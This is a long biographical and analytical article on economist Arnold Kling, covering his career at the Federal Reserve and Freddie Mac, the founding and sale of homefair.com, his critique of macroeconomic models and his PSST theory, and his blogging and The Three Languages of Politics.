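# Arnold Kling: his career, economic ideas, blogging, teaching and writing on AI

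## From MIT to the Federal Reserve, Freddie Mac and homefair.com

Arnold Kling (born 1954) is an American economist, author and blogger with a PhD from MIT. He worked for the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, and for the mortgage company Freddie Mac. In 1994 he started one of the first commercial sites on the web. Since selling it, he has taught, blogged and written books. His profile page at the Mercatus Center, a research center he belonged to, lists *Specialization and Trade* and *The Three Languages of Politics* among his books.

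### Swarthmore and Washington

Kling grew up in and around St. Louis, where his father taught political science, and entered Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania in 1971. He writes that he had been an anti-war radical in high school, but that the people on the left at college did not impress him, and that the professor who interested him most was Bernie Saffran, a moderate conservative who taught economics.

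Kling was taught Keynesian economics. John Maynard Keynes had argued in the 1930s that an economy can get stuck with high unemployment because people spend too little, and that the government can fix this by spending more or taxing less. In his 2013 *Memoirs of a Would-be Macroeconomist*, Kling recalls his first professor talking about "injections" and "leakages". Business investment and government purchases are injections, which add money to the stream of spending, while saving and taxes are leakages, which remove it. Whoever receives an injected dollar spends part of it, which becomes income for someone else, who spends part of that in turn. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, then $100 of new government purchases raises spending by $100, then $80, then $64 and so on, for a total of $500.

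Economists modeled inflation with the Phillips Curve, an observed trade-off in which low unemployment went with high inflation. Kling says that for the 1960s, one could estimate inflation reasonably well by subtracting the unemployment rate from 7.2 percent. Economists of the time thought policy makers could choose between combinations of unemployment and inflation. The formula broke down in the 1970s. In 1980 unemployment was about 7 percent, for which the formula gives inflation of roughly zero, but prices rose by 13.5 percent.

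Kling graduated in June 1975 and became a research assistant at the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress had just created so that it would no longer depend on the President's staff for budget estimates. He worked for Alan Blinder, a young Princeton professor who was there for the summer. Blinder wanted to see how different fuel prices would affect the economy. Kling knew the programming language FORTRAN better than the other assistants, so he got the job of moving a macroeconometric model (a set of equations fitted to national statistics and used to forecast the economy and simulate policies) from the Federal Reserve to a House of Representatives mainframe. Kling says he first began to doubt such models that summer, and he later rejected them altogether. He then spent most of a year as a research assistant at the Federal Reserve before starting graduate school at MIT in September 1976.

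### Rational expectations and the wrong adviser

He arrived during a dispute among economists. Keynesians had tried to repair the Phillips Curve by adding expectations to it. They reasoned that workers who have seen prices rise ask for bigger raises, which push prices up further. The model builders used past inflation to measure what workers expected, an assumption known as adaptive expectations.

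The cobweb model of farming, on which Kling had written a paper at Swarthmore, shows the trouble with it. Farmers have to plant before they know what price the harvest will bring, so they guess from the last harvest's price. After a low price they plant little, the crop is short and the price jumps. Then they plant a lot, and the price collapses. They make the same predictable mistake every year without learning from it. Kling found this odd, since economists usually assume that people are rational. He searched the library for a discussion of the problem and found a 1961 article by John Muth with "rational expectations" in the title, but he could not follow the mathematics.

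Muth argued that people use what they know about how the economy works, so their mistakes do not follow a pattern. In the early 1970s Robert Lucas, of the University of Chicago, applied this idea to the Phillips Curve. A central bank that lets prices rise can increase employment only if wages lag behind, because labor then becomes cheaper and firms hire more. But workers who see what the central bank is doing will ask for higher wages in advance, leaving real wages and employment unchanged. Lucas also concluded that the big forecasting models would fail whenever someone used them to guide policy, because a change of policy changes how people form the expectations on which the equations depend.

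MIT was in the Keynesian camp, but its two rising professors, Rudiger Dornbusch and Stanley Fischer, had adopted rational expectations and were working out the mathematics. Kling thought their models gave up too much economic relevance for rigor. He attached himself to Robert Solow, a famous Keynesian of an older generation who, Kling recalls, preferred to start with a specific numerical example and did not push fancy mathematics.

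Solow taught from a book by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud, whose argument assumes that prices and wages adjust slowly. If goods do not sell at the current price, firms lay off workers, who then buy less, so even more goods go unsold. This raises the question of why a shop with unsold goods does not cut its price.

Kling tried to answer that in his dissertation. If a shop raises its price, its regular customers notice on their next visit and check what other shops are charging, so the owner is cautious about raising it. If the shop cuts its price, other shops' customers won't switch unless they hear about it, and they won't hear about it unless the shop pays to advertise. Without advertising, the cut mostly benefits people who were already buying, and the cost of advertising reduces the gain from any new customers. So in a slump the owner may well leave the price alone and sell less.

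Kling still prefers this to the better-known explanation that Greg Mankiw popularized, in which firms hold prices steady because changing them costs money, as when a restaurant has to reprint its menu. He has a point, since advertising is a serious expense and printing a menu is not. But the theory seems lopsided. It explains prices that fail to fall better than prices that fail to rise, because in a general inflation, regular customers who shop around will find that everyone else has raised prices too. Kling was finishing it as American inflation headed into double digits. IW3C2's *About the author*, a biographical note from the organizers of an early web conference, lists his article "Imperfect Information and Price Rigidity" in *Economic Inquiry* for January 1982.

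He received his PhD in January 1980 and got almost no academic offers, which he attributes mainly to sponsorship. By his account, Dornbusch and Fischer had taken over placing MIT's macroeconomists, and a student who wrote on rational expectations under one of them got a good start. Solow praised all his students so warmly that hiring committees discounted his recommendations. In a 2012 post on Econlib, the economics site that hosted his blog, Kling added that MIT's training was "all about the math" and that he had never built up an impressive set of techniques. The economist Eric Rasmusen disagreed in the comments, recalling that MIT put a little mathematics into everything and had hardly any pure theorists.

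Kling's choice of adviser cannot fully explain why he didn't get a good academic offer. There were few openings in 1980, during a recession, and he turned down interviews with some schools in Texas for personal reasons. In another Econlib post (2012), he calls his class underachievers by MIT standards and partly blames the recession. One of the two macroeconomists who had looked most promising in the classroom also failed to get a good academic offer. Others in the class became professors at leading departments, though.

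### Six years at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve rehired Kling as an economist, largely because people there remembered him as a research assistant. He recounts in *My intellectual influences, part 3* that he started in a section that studied banks, then moved to housing, to the section that forecast output, unemployment and inflation, to international economics, and finally back to banks.

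For a time Kling coordinated the staff forecast, a sought-after post. He found the work more clerical than substantive because more senior people made the real judgments. Economists entered their own estimates of consumer spending, investment, government purchases and trade into Ruth, a program named after a former research assistant. It worked much like a giant spreadsheet and made sure that everything added up. The staff did not take the forecast from the big econometric model. When Kling was a research assistant, the forecast also had to support whatever policy the chairman favored, even if the staff thought another outcome more likely, and he noticed little change in the process when he came back. In the international division, he spent some time on a puzzling result the econometric model produced when the dollar fell, which turned out to come from a mistake in the model.

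Kling had time to read during long stretches without assignments. He learned from Marcia Stigum's book on the money market, not from a professor or colleague, how the central bank moved interest rates from day to day. It mostly made very short loans to bond dealers, who handed over bonds as security and bought them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. Textbooks described outright purchases and sales of bonds instead.

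He also taught himself finance, which involves breaking financial contracts into simpler parts. His first published paper did this for a mortgage that lenders were proposing when interest rates were very high. The borrower would get lower monthly payments in exchange for giving the lender a share of the rise in the house's value after ten years. Kling pointed out that the borrower could get the same relief by postponing a fixed sum for ten years, and that sharing the appreciation only made the size of that sum uncertain.

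Kling calls the institution a terrible fit and thinks he stayed too long. He describes its culture as "tight", a term he borrows from the sociologist Michele Gelfand, and says it was so tight that it drove out his section chief, whom most organizations would have considered a perfectly good team player.

### Pricing default at Freddie Mac

In December 1986 Kling moved to Freddie Mac, a company that Congress had chartered in 1970 to bring more money into home lending. It buys mortgages from lenders, packages them into securities and sells those to investors. For a fee, it guarantees the investors against the risk that homeowners will stop paying, so the size of that fee matters a great deal.

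Two of his new colleagues, Chet Foster and Bob Van Order, had developed a theory that treats default as an option. A borrower who owes more than the house is worth can give up the house instead of repaying the difference, and the value of that option depends on how house prices might move. In *My intellectual influences part 4*, Kling describes his contribution as putting together the team of economists and programmers who turned their theory into working simulations.

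In a 2008 post on Econlib he explains how the company used the results. On a $100,000 house, a buyer who puts down 20 percent owes $80,000 and still has $10,000 of equity to protect if the price falls by a tenth. A buyer who puts down 5 percent owes $95,000 and after the same fall is $5,000 under water. Large falls are rare, so the average loss on a loan is small, and the fee has to cover that average. But the company also has to survive the rare case, so the economists ran what they called a stress test. They assumed a severe fall in house prices, worked out how much capital Freddie Mac would need to absorb the losses, and set the capital charge for each kind of loan accordingly. For buyers who would live in the house and put down 20 percent, the charge was lower than the capital regulators made banks hold against the same loans, so Freddie Mac could compete easily. For landlords and buyers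 with small down payments, it was so high that Freddie Mac hardly competed.

The new charges led to a conflict with the multifamily division, which guaranteed loans on apartment buildings and now found it very hard to win business. The division's managers protested, and they had a case, because the government expected Freddie Mac to support housing for people on low incomes. The chief financial officer asked the economists what authority they had to dictate prices. Kling admits he was very combative, and one colleague proposed a rule against his writing memos on Fridays.

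The division had been lending to slumlords who took the cash, let the buildings rot and left Freddie Mac to deal with the consequences. The chief executive and the chief financial officer nearly lost their jobs over the losses. The economists' standing in the company rose, and for years afterwards management put financial health ahead of low-income lending. The defaults vindicated the model in an odd way, since they were much worse than it had predicted. It had not allowed for the division's terrible risk controls. In replies under the post, Van Order judged it "mostly right", and Foster thought it excellent but incomplete.

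Later Kling looked into using artificial intelligence for mortgage underwriting, the process of deciding which applicants should get a loan. The systems then in development followed rules meant to copy a human underwriter, and he considered them expensive and inferior. Credit scoring companies did better by searching masses of credit bureau records for whatever predicted default. One strong predictor was the share of their credit card limits that people had already used, which human underwriters had overlooked entirely. Kling urged the company to adopt credit scores, but how much more he did is a little unclear. The web conference note credits him with designing the automated underwriting system, while on his own page he says only that he helped with the research.

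Kling calls business the best school of his life, and the lessons he describes contradict his training in economics. Textbooks assume that a manager knows the demand for a product and the cost of making it, but the managers he met knew neither and had to guess. Departments pursued conflicting goals, and nobody, including the chief executive, understood the whole company. He came to see every organization as a dysfunctional family and to ask what eliminates the ones that perform badly. His answer for companies was that customers can leave. He thought elections were a weaker check on government, which made him more pessimistic about it.

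### homefair.com

Kling writes in *My intellectual influences, part 5* that he became a "net-head" when someone took him to a basement to see Mosaic, an early graphical web browser. In late April 1994 he quit Freddie Mac to start The Homebuyer's Fair, a site for people buying homes, later called homefair.com. It opened on June 1, 1994, when, according to Kling's *All About The Homebuyer's Fair*, the web had a few hundred commercial sites. At first it offered articles and one mortgage payment calculator.

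Kling had no business plan, and he admits in *A Series of Miscalculations* (Kling, 1999) how little he had thought through. He could not get his own computer onto the web, so the head of his internet provider had to drive over and install the software. He later reflected that if someone who knew how to program could not manage it, home buyers were unlikely to come online in large numbers. In January 1995 he asked the head of his accounting firm, who estimated that the company was worth $20,000, and perhaps $1 million after five years of work.

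So he went back to his old job. The official biographies leave this out. Cato Institute's *Arnold Kling* and Law & Liberty's *Arnold Kling* both end his time at Freddie Mac in 1994, and his memoir goes straight from quitting to finding partners. In the 1999 essay, he returns in 1995 and later quits a second time, and an old version of his home page gives the dates as "1987-1994 and 1995-1997". The omission makes his move look bolder than it was. He had taken care to stay on good terms with his employer, and he says he was willing to start the site more because he had something to fall back on than because he believed in it. For about two years he worked on it for an hour before work, an hour at night and much of the weekend.

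A partner kept the business going. In May 1995 Kling began working with a small relocation company in Scottsdale, Arizona, which knew the real estate industry and could bring in sponsors. They built a calculator that compared the cost of living in two cities. In 1996 he exchanged his company for a quarter of a joint one. The largest newspaper publisher in Arizona then invested, and Kling went full time again. The site often had technical problems. He had chosen a Netscape web server because it looked easier to program, but it crashed every few minutes under the load, and replacing it took a year.

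On October 11, 1999, the internet company Homestore.com bought the business for $85 million, far more than the accountant's guess of $1 million. InternetNews' *Homestore.com Buys Homefair.com for $85 Million* (1999), published the next day, reported traffic of about 2.7 million visitors a month. The sale included the Scottsdale relocation business as well as the website. Little of the money went to Kling, because the newspaper company owned 80 percent and numerous partners shared the rest. He puts his own share at "a couple of percent". Two percent would have been $1.7 million, but he ended up with less because part of the payment came in stock that later became worthless. He says it was still enough that he no longer had to earn a regular salary.

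The essay is mostly a list of wrong predictions. When banner ads appeared, Kling told an online discussion group that they were "so stupid" that he doubted anyone would click on them, and he made no effort to sell any. As a judge for an internet commerce award in 1995, he refused to endorse Yahoo because he thought its hand-made directory of websites would not keep up with the growth of the web. By October 1999 Yahoo's stock market value was close to $50 billion. He expected micropayments (payments of less than a dollar or even a penny) to become widespread, but admitted five years later that he had never made one. He also expected a quick cure for spam, and thought America Online would eventually be killed by giving its members access to the web. In 1997 he and his partners considered buying Mapquest, which was worth nearly half a billion dollars two years later, but decided against it because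 of a few million dollars of debt.

Kling graded his own forecasts five months before the dot-com crash, partly by share prices, which makes some of them look worse than they were. In August 1995, for example, he had predicted that Wall Street's enthusiasm for the internet would not last. It lasted until March 2000, after which those still invested lost heavily.

Kling concluded from this that business is very forgiving of mistakes. He expanded the argument in his first book, *Under the Radar*, for which he interviewed more than two dozen other founders who had started internet companies without venture capital. Kling argued that venture capitalists would not look at a company unless it might be worth $1 billion, while a founder could be quite content with $5 million or $10 million, which left plenty of room for companies in between. He advised founders to start selling rather than begin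 with a business plan, because customers' reactions teach more than a plan does. That fits his own case well enough. But he presented the people he interviewed as successes for the reader to measure up to, and founders whose mistakes had sunk them might have found business less forgiving.

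## Why he rejected mainstream macroeconomics, and what he proposed instead

The 2008 financial crisis brought Kling back to macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole, after more than twenty years away. Over the next few years, partly on the blog EconLog, he argued that the standard models were useless for making policy, and he proposed his own theory.

### The trouble with macroeconometric models

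Ten days before Barack Obama took office in January 2009, two of his economists, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, published a memo on a planned stimulus package of government spending and tax cuts to fight the recession. They estimated that raising government purchases by 1 percent of GDP (the country's yearly output) for two years would raise output by 1.57 percent, and that the package would add 3,675,000 jobs. They warned that their estimates were unusually uncertain but gave no ranges. In *Macroeconometrics* (2011), Kling objects that the science behind such figures is so poor that it can rule out almost nothing, and that the true effect on output could be a rise of more than 5 percent or a fall of more than 2 percent.

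He had worked with these models in his twenties and thirties. By his account, the modeler decides in advance which things affect, say, consumer spending, and then has a computer find the numbers that best fit past data. If the results look odd, the modeler changes the equation and tries again, often many times. If the finished equation still puts consumer spending 2 percent too low this quarter, and the modeler has a hunch that the error will last, he raises the forecast for every later quarter by 2 percent. This correction is called an "add factor", and in the 1970s three consulting firms sold forecasts full of them. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that the models were not very accurate with add factors and hopeless without them.

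The deeper problem is a shortage of data. An economist who wants to know how the minimum wage affects teenage unemployment can compare many cities and allow for differences in their size and industries. Someone who studies the whole economy has only one history and must compare one quarter of a year with another. Twenty years of data contain 80 quarters, but each quarter depends so heavily on the one before that Kling thinks 20 observations may be a fairer count. Going further back doesn't help much, because the economy of 1975 was too different. There are also thousands of plausible equations. House prices might matter through their level or their rate of change, and immediately or after a delay. Kling writes that "the degrees of freedom belong to the modeler, not to the data", meaning that with so few observations, modelers can't determine which equation is right and so rely on their own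 beliefs to choose one.

This is why he calls the 1.57 a fabrication. Economists get it by running a model with and without the extra spending and comparing the results. The answer follows from equations that someone chose beforehand, and Kling says that typing "1.57" into a computer and printing it out would have been just as informative. In 2010 the administration announced that the stimulus had saved or created between 2.5 and 3.6 million jobs. Kling says the modelers had simply rerun the same simulation, even though unemployment had reached 10 percent and forecasters had expected it to peak at about 8.

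Kling is right that a model that assumes spending creates jobs can't be evidence that the stimulus did. But the high unemployment doesn't prove that the stimulus failed, because the slump may have been deeper than forecasters realized. Kling has a liberal economist make this point in one of the dialogues in his memoir. He is less careful in *Patterns of Sustainable Specialization and Trade* (2012), a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, where he writes that policies such as the 2009 stimulus "have not been successful", although by his own argument the data can't show this.

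### The MIT approach, insiders and outsiders

Kling blames much of this on MIT, where he went to graduate school. During the Second World War the US government used mathematics to allocate scarce resources, and afterwards it was willing to fund mathematical economics. MIT's economics department, led by the textbook author Paul Samuelson, benefited greatly. In *MIT's Model Economics Department*, Kling accuses it of "seeing like a state", a phrase from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that rulers use censuses and property records to make a society easier for them to understand. Kling thinks MIT's models do something similar for officials who want to steer the economy. The Phillips Curve is one of his examples.

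What Kling calls "the MIT approach" assumes that economists and policy makers can know things that are "beyond their grasp", a phrase the Cato Institute quotes from his later book. Kling's criticism is close to the view of Friedrich Hayek, who called his 1974 Nobel lecture "The Pretence of Knowledge". Kling prefers to compare the economy to a rainforest than to a machine with a repair manual.

In his memoir, Kling also gives a social explanation for why the models survive. He divides macroeconomists into Insiders and Outsiders. His main example of an Insider is Stanley Fischer, who had gone on from MIT to run Israel's central bank. In a 2013 interview, Fischer defended the bailouts and the stimulus by saying that every respectable economist he knew agreed with them. Robert Shiller of Yale is an Outsider, though he won a Nobel Prize that same year. During the housing bubble, Shiller asked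 home buyers how much they expected prices to rise, and they said about 10 percent a year. Kling says other economists thought it flaky to ask people what they expect, and most would instead have written down a model of what buyers ought to expect.

Kling sympathizes with the Outsiders, but he disagrees with three of them, Shiller, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, about what the government should do. He admits that ideology is probably the best explanation for the disagreement. Economists who want a bigger government nearly always believe that stimulus works, and those who want a smaller one mostly don't. Kling himself moved to the right on the size of government before he stopped believing in stimulus. Because his own theory also suggests that the government should do less, this history is a good reason to check the theory carefully.

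### Patterns of sustainable specialization and trade

In the textbook account, which goes back to Keynes, a recession starts when total spending, or aggregate demand, falls too low and prices are slow to adjust. When spending recovers, with or without help from the government, laid-off workers get their jobs back.

Kling's alternative is patterns of sustainable specialization and trade, or PSST. A pattern is a way of dividing work among people and firms, who then trade what they make. It is sustainable if it is profitable, because a pattern that loses money must eventually end. Unemployment rises when old patterns stop being profitable and entrepreneurs have not yet discovered enough new ones. Kling first called the idea "recalculation", according to Noahpinion's blog post *PSST* (2011). He sets it out most fully in his *Capitalism and Society* article, also titled *PSST* (2011).

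He gives the example of four chefs. Bao and Leroy run a restaurant that serves curried baked beans, while Esteban and Marcel serve pupusas, a Central American stuffed flatbread, in a wine and mushroom sauce. Both restaurants fail. Lower prices would not have saved them, because the food was a bad idea. The chefs need to discover that Bao should work with Marcel, cooking French-Vietnamese food, and Esteban with Leroy, cooking Tex-Mex. This differs from the "structural unemployment" in textbooks, in which workers lack the skills for available jobs, because the jobs these chefs need won't exist until someone thinks of the new restaurants.

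The same thing can happen to a whole town, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 workers each earn $600 a week. Sixty of them make shoes. Each makes 10 pairs a week, which sell for $60 a pair, so the town spends $36,000 a week on shoes. Leaving aside materials, machines and profit, all of that goes to the shoemakers as wages. The other 40 workers sell $24,000 worth of other things. Then a new machine lets each shoemaker make 20 pairs a week, and competition brings the price down to $30. At that price the town wants 800 pairs a week. Forty shoemakers can make those, so the other 20 lose their jobs.

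Weekly spending in the town has fallen from $60,000 to $48,000. Kling considers this a symptom, and thinks the real problem is that nobody knows what the 20 former shoemakers should do. A textbook economist might instead conclude that the town needs another $12,000 of spending. Suppose five of the shoemakers open a restaurant. It takes in $2,000 a week, but their wages would come to $3,000, so it closes. Six others repair bicycles and take in $3,600, enough to pay them $600 each, so they stay in business. Once all 20 have found work that covers their wages, spending is back to $60,000 and the town is richer than before. The government could hire them in the meantime, but Kling argues that such jobs last only as long as taxpayers or lenders keep paying for them.

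A national recession requires many patterns to fail at about the same time. Kling attributes this to firms putting off job cuts. Hiring and training people is expensive, so a firm that has a bad year keeps its workers in case things improve. When it decides the change is permanent, perhaps because its competitors are closing or credit is tight, it cuts a lot of jobs at once. New industries take much longer to grow. The car took a few decades to create all the jobs at gas stations and similar businesses, but when stations switched to self-service in the 1970s, most of the attendants were gone within a few years.

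His main historical case is the Great Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field found that productivity grew unusually fast between 1929 and 1941, as factories reorganized around small electric motors and trucks took over some of the railroads' work. Field treats this as separate from the collapse in demand, but Kling thinks both were part of the same upheaval. Machines replaced cigar rollers and the glass-blowers who made light bulbs, and those jobs never came back. The new jobs, in suburban construction, wholesaling and retail, appeared largely after the war and went to a better educated generation. The high school graduation rate rose from 29 percent in 1931 to 59 percent in 1950.

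### The crisis of 2008

Kling had spent years working out how a fall in house prices would affect Freddie Mac, but he did not foresee its collapse. He writes that when the subprime mortgage crisis began, he expected Freddie Mac and its larger rival Fannie Mae to come out fine. He did not know how many high-risk mortgages Freddie Mac had taken on since he left.

Kling now explains the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with what he calls contingent solvency. A bank or mortgage company borrows for short periods and holds risky assets that take years to pay off. Its solvency can depend on whether lenders trust it. Before the crisis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could borrow at less than a quarter of a percentage point above the US Treasury's rate, which left them a profit on the mortgages they held. When lenders got nervous, they demanded more than a full point above the Treasury rate, and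 the profit disappeared. The government took over both companies in September 2008. Kling thinks they might have survived even their losses on defaults if their borrowing had stayed cheap.

Kling gives the crisis a smaller role in the long slump than most economists do, who believe it caused the slump by reducing spending. He argues that many jobs in construction, mortgage lending and finance had never been sustainable because they depended on house prices that kept rising. At the same time, the internet and foreign competition had made many other jobs unprofitable, and firms had been slow to cut them. The panic made firms cut these jobs, though he thinks they would have done so eventually anyway. It also made investors more cautious, so fewer people started the young, fast-growing companies that create most new jobs. Employment fell from 138.1 million in January 2008 to 129.3 million in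 February 2010, and in October 2013 it was still below its old peak.

### Why most industries shrink together

The usual objection to theories like this one is that nearly every industry shrinks in a recession. If the problem were a move from old industries to new ones, some should be growing. The economist Peter Howitt of Brown University makes this point in *Patterns of Sustainable Specialization and Trade* (2011), a comment in the journal that published Kling's article. In the invented town, the barber would lose customers too, even though nobody has built a machine that cuts hair.

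Howitt thinks total spending explains this. When a firm fails, its workers have less to spend, which hurts other firms and causes some of them to fail too. Keeping spending up can therefore help workers move to new jobs, because it encourages growing firms to hire and keeps declining ones alive a little longer. Most Americans who change jobs do so without becoming unemployed in between. Kling had already conceded part of this in his article, noting that if laid-off workers buy less, aggregate demand comes back into the theory.

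Kling raises the objection himself in his 2012 paper and answers it by comparing recessions. In the 1973–75 recession, the US lost 1.26 million jobs, nearly all of them in durable goods such as cars and appliances. In the 2007–09 recession, it lost 7.79 million, less than a fifth of them in durable goods. Kling argues that the textbook theory cannot easily explain this, because many of the other industries had hardly reacted to earlier falls in demand. Productivity also rose, as one would expect if firms were getting rid of workers they no longer needed.

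The productivity figures support Kling's view, but the spread of job losses across industries seems to support Howitt's at least as much. A very large fall in spending could affect industries that smaller falls had not. By Kling's own count, house building, which had the most obviously unsustainable jobs, lost only 263,000 during the recession, about 3 percent of all job losses.

Kling has a better answer in his memoir. Most people in a modern company don't make anything that can be counted. They train staff, manage information or improve the way the company works, and their employer can only guess whether they are worth their salaries. Kling suggests that firms in many industries had been keeping workers who were only "possibly productive", and that the crisis made them all cut back at once. This would explain why business services lost 1.6 million jobs. But the explanation relies on a financial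 panic to set off the layoffs, which brings Kling closer to the mainstream than he usually sounds. He acknowledges in the 2011 article that explanations of this kind overlap with the textbook one.

Job vacancies pose another difficulty. Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz argued in 1986 that if workers only needed to move to different industries, the industries that wanted them would advertise more jobs during recessions, but vacancies don't rise. Kling replies that the firms that will eventually hire these workers may not exist yet. That is possible, but no one can check it during the recession.

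Kling says he would concede that the problem was aggregate demand if the jobs that come back in a recovery are mostly the same ones that disappeared. If they are almost all different, he would count that in favor of PSST. The first half of this test is fair, but the second is weaker, because a long slump caused by low spending would also destroy firms, and the firms that replaced them years later would probably offer different jobs too.

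Howitt also objects that Kling has named a new theory without supplying one. He says nobody has explained step by step how millions of people coordinate their work without a planner, and until someone does, it is hard to say what goes wrong in a recession. He adds that Keynes did not explain it either, and he agrees with Kling that mainstream models ignore the problem. Howitt himself simulates economies on a computer, with simple firms that open, trade and fail. Kling thinks the economy is too complex for equations, and he admits that he cannot put all the costs of adjustment into a mathematical model. When he posted his papers on Econlib in February 2012, a reader asked what PSST actually predicts. The 2011 article predicts that most jobs lost in a sharp recession will not return, but it gives no numbers or dates. In the memoir Kling dismisses the textbook theory as a set of "just-so stories",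 though a year earlier he had called his own account of the Depression and the recent slump "something of a 'just-so' story".

### Specialization and Trade

Kling turned the theory into a general introduction to economics in *Specialization and Trade* (2016). It begins with the example of a bowl of cereal. People have to mine metal, make tools, grow and process wheat, and turn trees into boxes to produce one, and hardly any of them ever meet. He contrasts this with the "GDP factory", his name for treating the whole economy as one plant that makes one product and sometimes runs below capacity.

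Much of the book is about what makes so much specialization possible. People learn from prices which resources are scarce, and entrepreneurs learn from profits and losses whether they have found a good use for them. A central planner has neither prices nor profits and losses to learn from. People also have to trust strangers, so every society needs some way to "reward cooperators and punish defectors", such as law, religion or reputation. Kling accepts that societies nearly always need a government as well, though officials may abuse the power it gives them. Banks and other financial firms let savers pay for projects that take years, but relying on these firms makes the economy vulnerable when trust in them rises too high or collapses.

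Kling argues that showing a market fails in a model is not enough to justify government intervention, because the model may be wrong and the government may do worse. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2016), he says the best way to encourage new kinds of work is probably to rethink policies that "restrict competition, discourage innovation, and retard mobility". A character in his memoir whose views are close to his own gives the example of licensing in Maryland, which began to require a doctorate from new physical therapists but let those already practicing continue without one. In 2011 Kling had also suggested wage subsidies, which would require the government to do more.

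Jonathan Yoe, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed the book in *Economic growth through the lens of changing patterns of specialization and trade* (2019). He explains its argument clearly and raises no real objection. The economist Dirk Niepelt is more critical in *Arnold Kling's "Specialization and Trade, A Re-Introduction to Economics"*. He finds most of what Kling says about prices, trust and government entirely mainstream, although Niepelt would use taxes more often to correct market failures. He also thinks Kling is attacking the macroeconomics taught to undergraduates. Researchers now build models with many kinds of households, with innovation, and with workers who have to search for jobs, so Niepelt considers the disagreement one "of degree rather than substance". He blames the "experts" who base policy advice on models that are too simple.

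Those experts were Kling's main target in 2011, so he and Niepelt agree about a good deal, but they disagree about academic research. Niepelt values models because they help economists understand one mechanism at a time, while Kling had written that neither the forecasters nor the academic theorists produce anything useful. Kling may be too harsh on academic research. His story of the four chefs is itself a simple model, and it explains his idea better than his general statements do.

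### Knowledge and power

*Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2009) applies the same concern about knowledge to politics. Kling argues that as people specialize, knowledge becomes more dispersed while political power becomes more concentrated, so those who make the big decisions understand less and less of what they are deciding. In the subtitle, he blames this mismatch for the financial crisis and calls it a threat to democracy. One of his remedies, according to a reader's comment on Econlib, was to let taxpayers send their taxes to competing nonprofits instead of government agencies. The argument fits the regulators of 2008 well, but it also fits the banks, since Kling himself says that even a bank's managers find it hard to know its condition.

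In an earlier book, *Crisis of Abundance* (2006), Kling argued that Americans spend so much on health care largely because they use so many specialists, scans and procedures, often for a small benefit. Insurers and the government pay most of the bills, so patients have little reason to ask whether a test is worth the money. He wanted people to pay for more of their ordinary care themselves and keep insurance for very large expenses. That would save money, but it depends on patients being able to tell which scans are useful.

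## Blogging and The Three Languages of Politics

Kling began blogging in 1999, the year he and his partners sold homefair.com. On his first blog, the Internet Bubble Monitor, he made fun of the prices investors were paying for internet stocks. Since then he has written for several economics blogs. His most widely read book, *The Three Languages of Politics*, came from his worry about how professional and amateur commentators argue with each other.

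### EconLog

In January 2002 Kling started a blog called Great Questions of Economics. That was more than a year and a half before the well-known blog Marginal Revolution, according to Mark Perry's *Economics Blogosphere Transitions* (2012). Kling's blog became EconLog in late January 2003 and began allowing reader comments, as EconLog's *FAQ* explains. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, joined in 2005 and stayed until 2022, based on the dates in his *About the Blog*. The economist David Henderson joined in 2008.

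Kling borrowed some of Caplan's ideas and rejected others, and the two disagree about economic education. Caplan believes that the more economics people learn, the more libertarian they become. In *The Three Languages of Politics* (Kling, 2017), Kling mentions this belief while discussing people who dream of getting rid of rival ideologies, just after progressives who want to be rid of Fox News and conservatives who want to be rid of radical professors. He says he would rather people had open minds than agreed with him. The comparison is a little unfair to Caplan, since an economics course doesn't silence anyone, and Kling has taught economics himself.

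On August 24, 2012, in *My Last Post* (Kling, 2012), Kling told readers that he was choosing "exit rather than voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organization and for staying to complain. He said he would write essays instead. Dozens of readers said they would miss him, and a few asked how an essay differed from a blog post. On November 24, EconLog (2012) announced that he was blogging again.

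### askblog

Kling named his new blog askblog, after his initials (Arnold S. Kling). In his opening post, he wrote that he had quit EconLog mainly because he was busy with an online education start-up, which had since shrunk to a tool for his own classes. He had missed the conversation among bloggers, but he didn't go back to EconLog because he wanted full control over the content to model a particular style of argument. His motto was "taking the most charitable view of those who disagree".

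Kling reasoned that someone writing about a divisive issue can try to open minds on the other side, open minds on his own side, or close minds on his own side. He thought most opinion columns and blog posts did the last, and he promised to avoid it, along with put-downs, cheap shots and straw men.

Kling has not always kept to this. In *To My Readers*, an introduction to his current newsletter that he updated in 2025, he complains that the columnist Paul Krugman claims to have looked into conservatives' hearts and found evil motives. Kling adds that Krugman "knows better", which is also a claim about what another person privately thinks.

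### The three axes

Kling self-published *The Three Languages of Politics* as an e-book in 2013. In it, he argues that politically engaged Americans belong to three tribes, each with its own language. Progressives describe politics as a struggle between oppressors and the oppressed. Conservatives describe it as civilization against barbarism, and libertarians as liberty against coercion. Kling calls each contrast an axis and the theory the three-axes model.

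Kling suggests finding out which language you speak by thinking of a commentator you like and asking whom that person cannot stand. It might be people who don't care about the oppression of women, minorities and the poor, people who don't care about an assault on the traditions that support civilization, or people who don't care when the government takes away others' choices.

The progressive axis classifies groups of people more than actions. When students shout down a conservative speaker, conservatives may call it oppression, but Kling says progressives would never agree that conservatives are an oppressed class.

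Kling thinks people can fit almost any event to any of the axes. His starkest example is the Holocaust, from which each group can draw a lesson it already believed. A conservative can see it as what happens when institutions break down, since defeat in war, hyperinflation and depression had led Germans to abandon theirs. A progressive can see it as the extreme result of prejudice against a minority. A libertarian can point out that both Nazis and Communists murdered millions, and conclude that no government should have so much power.

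*Can We Improve Political Discourse?* (Kling, 2019), an essay for the Cato Institute's online debate journal Cato Unbound, applies the model to the professional football players who knelt during the national anthem. Progressives saw African Americans as a historically oppressed class, so they placed anyone who objected to the kneeling on the side of the oppressors. Conservatives saw the flag and the anthem as symbols of civilization, so they took disrespect for them as support for barbarism. Libertarians thought that standing at attention for an anthem amounts to worshiping the state and that it would be best to drop the ritual. The libertarian view fits the model less neatly than the other two because it takes no side between the players and their critics.

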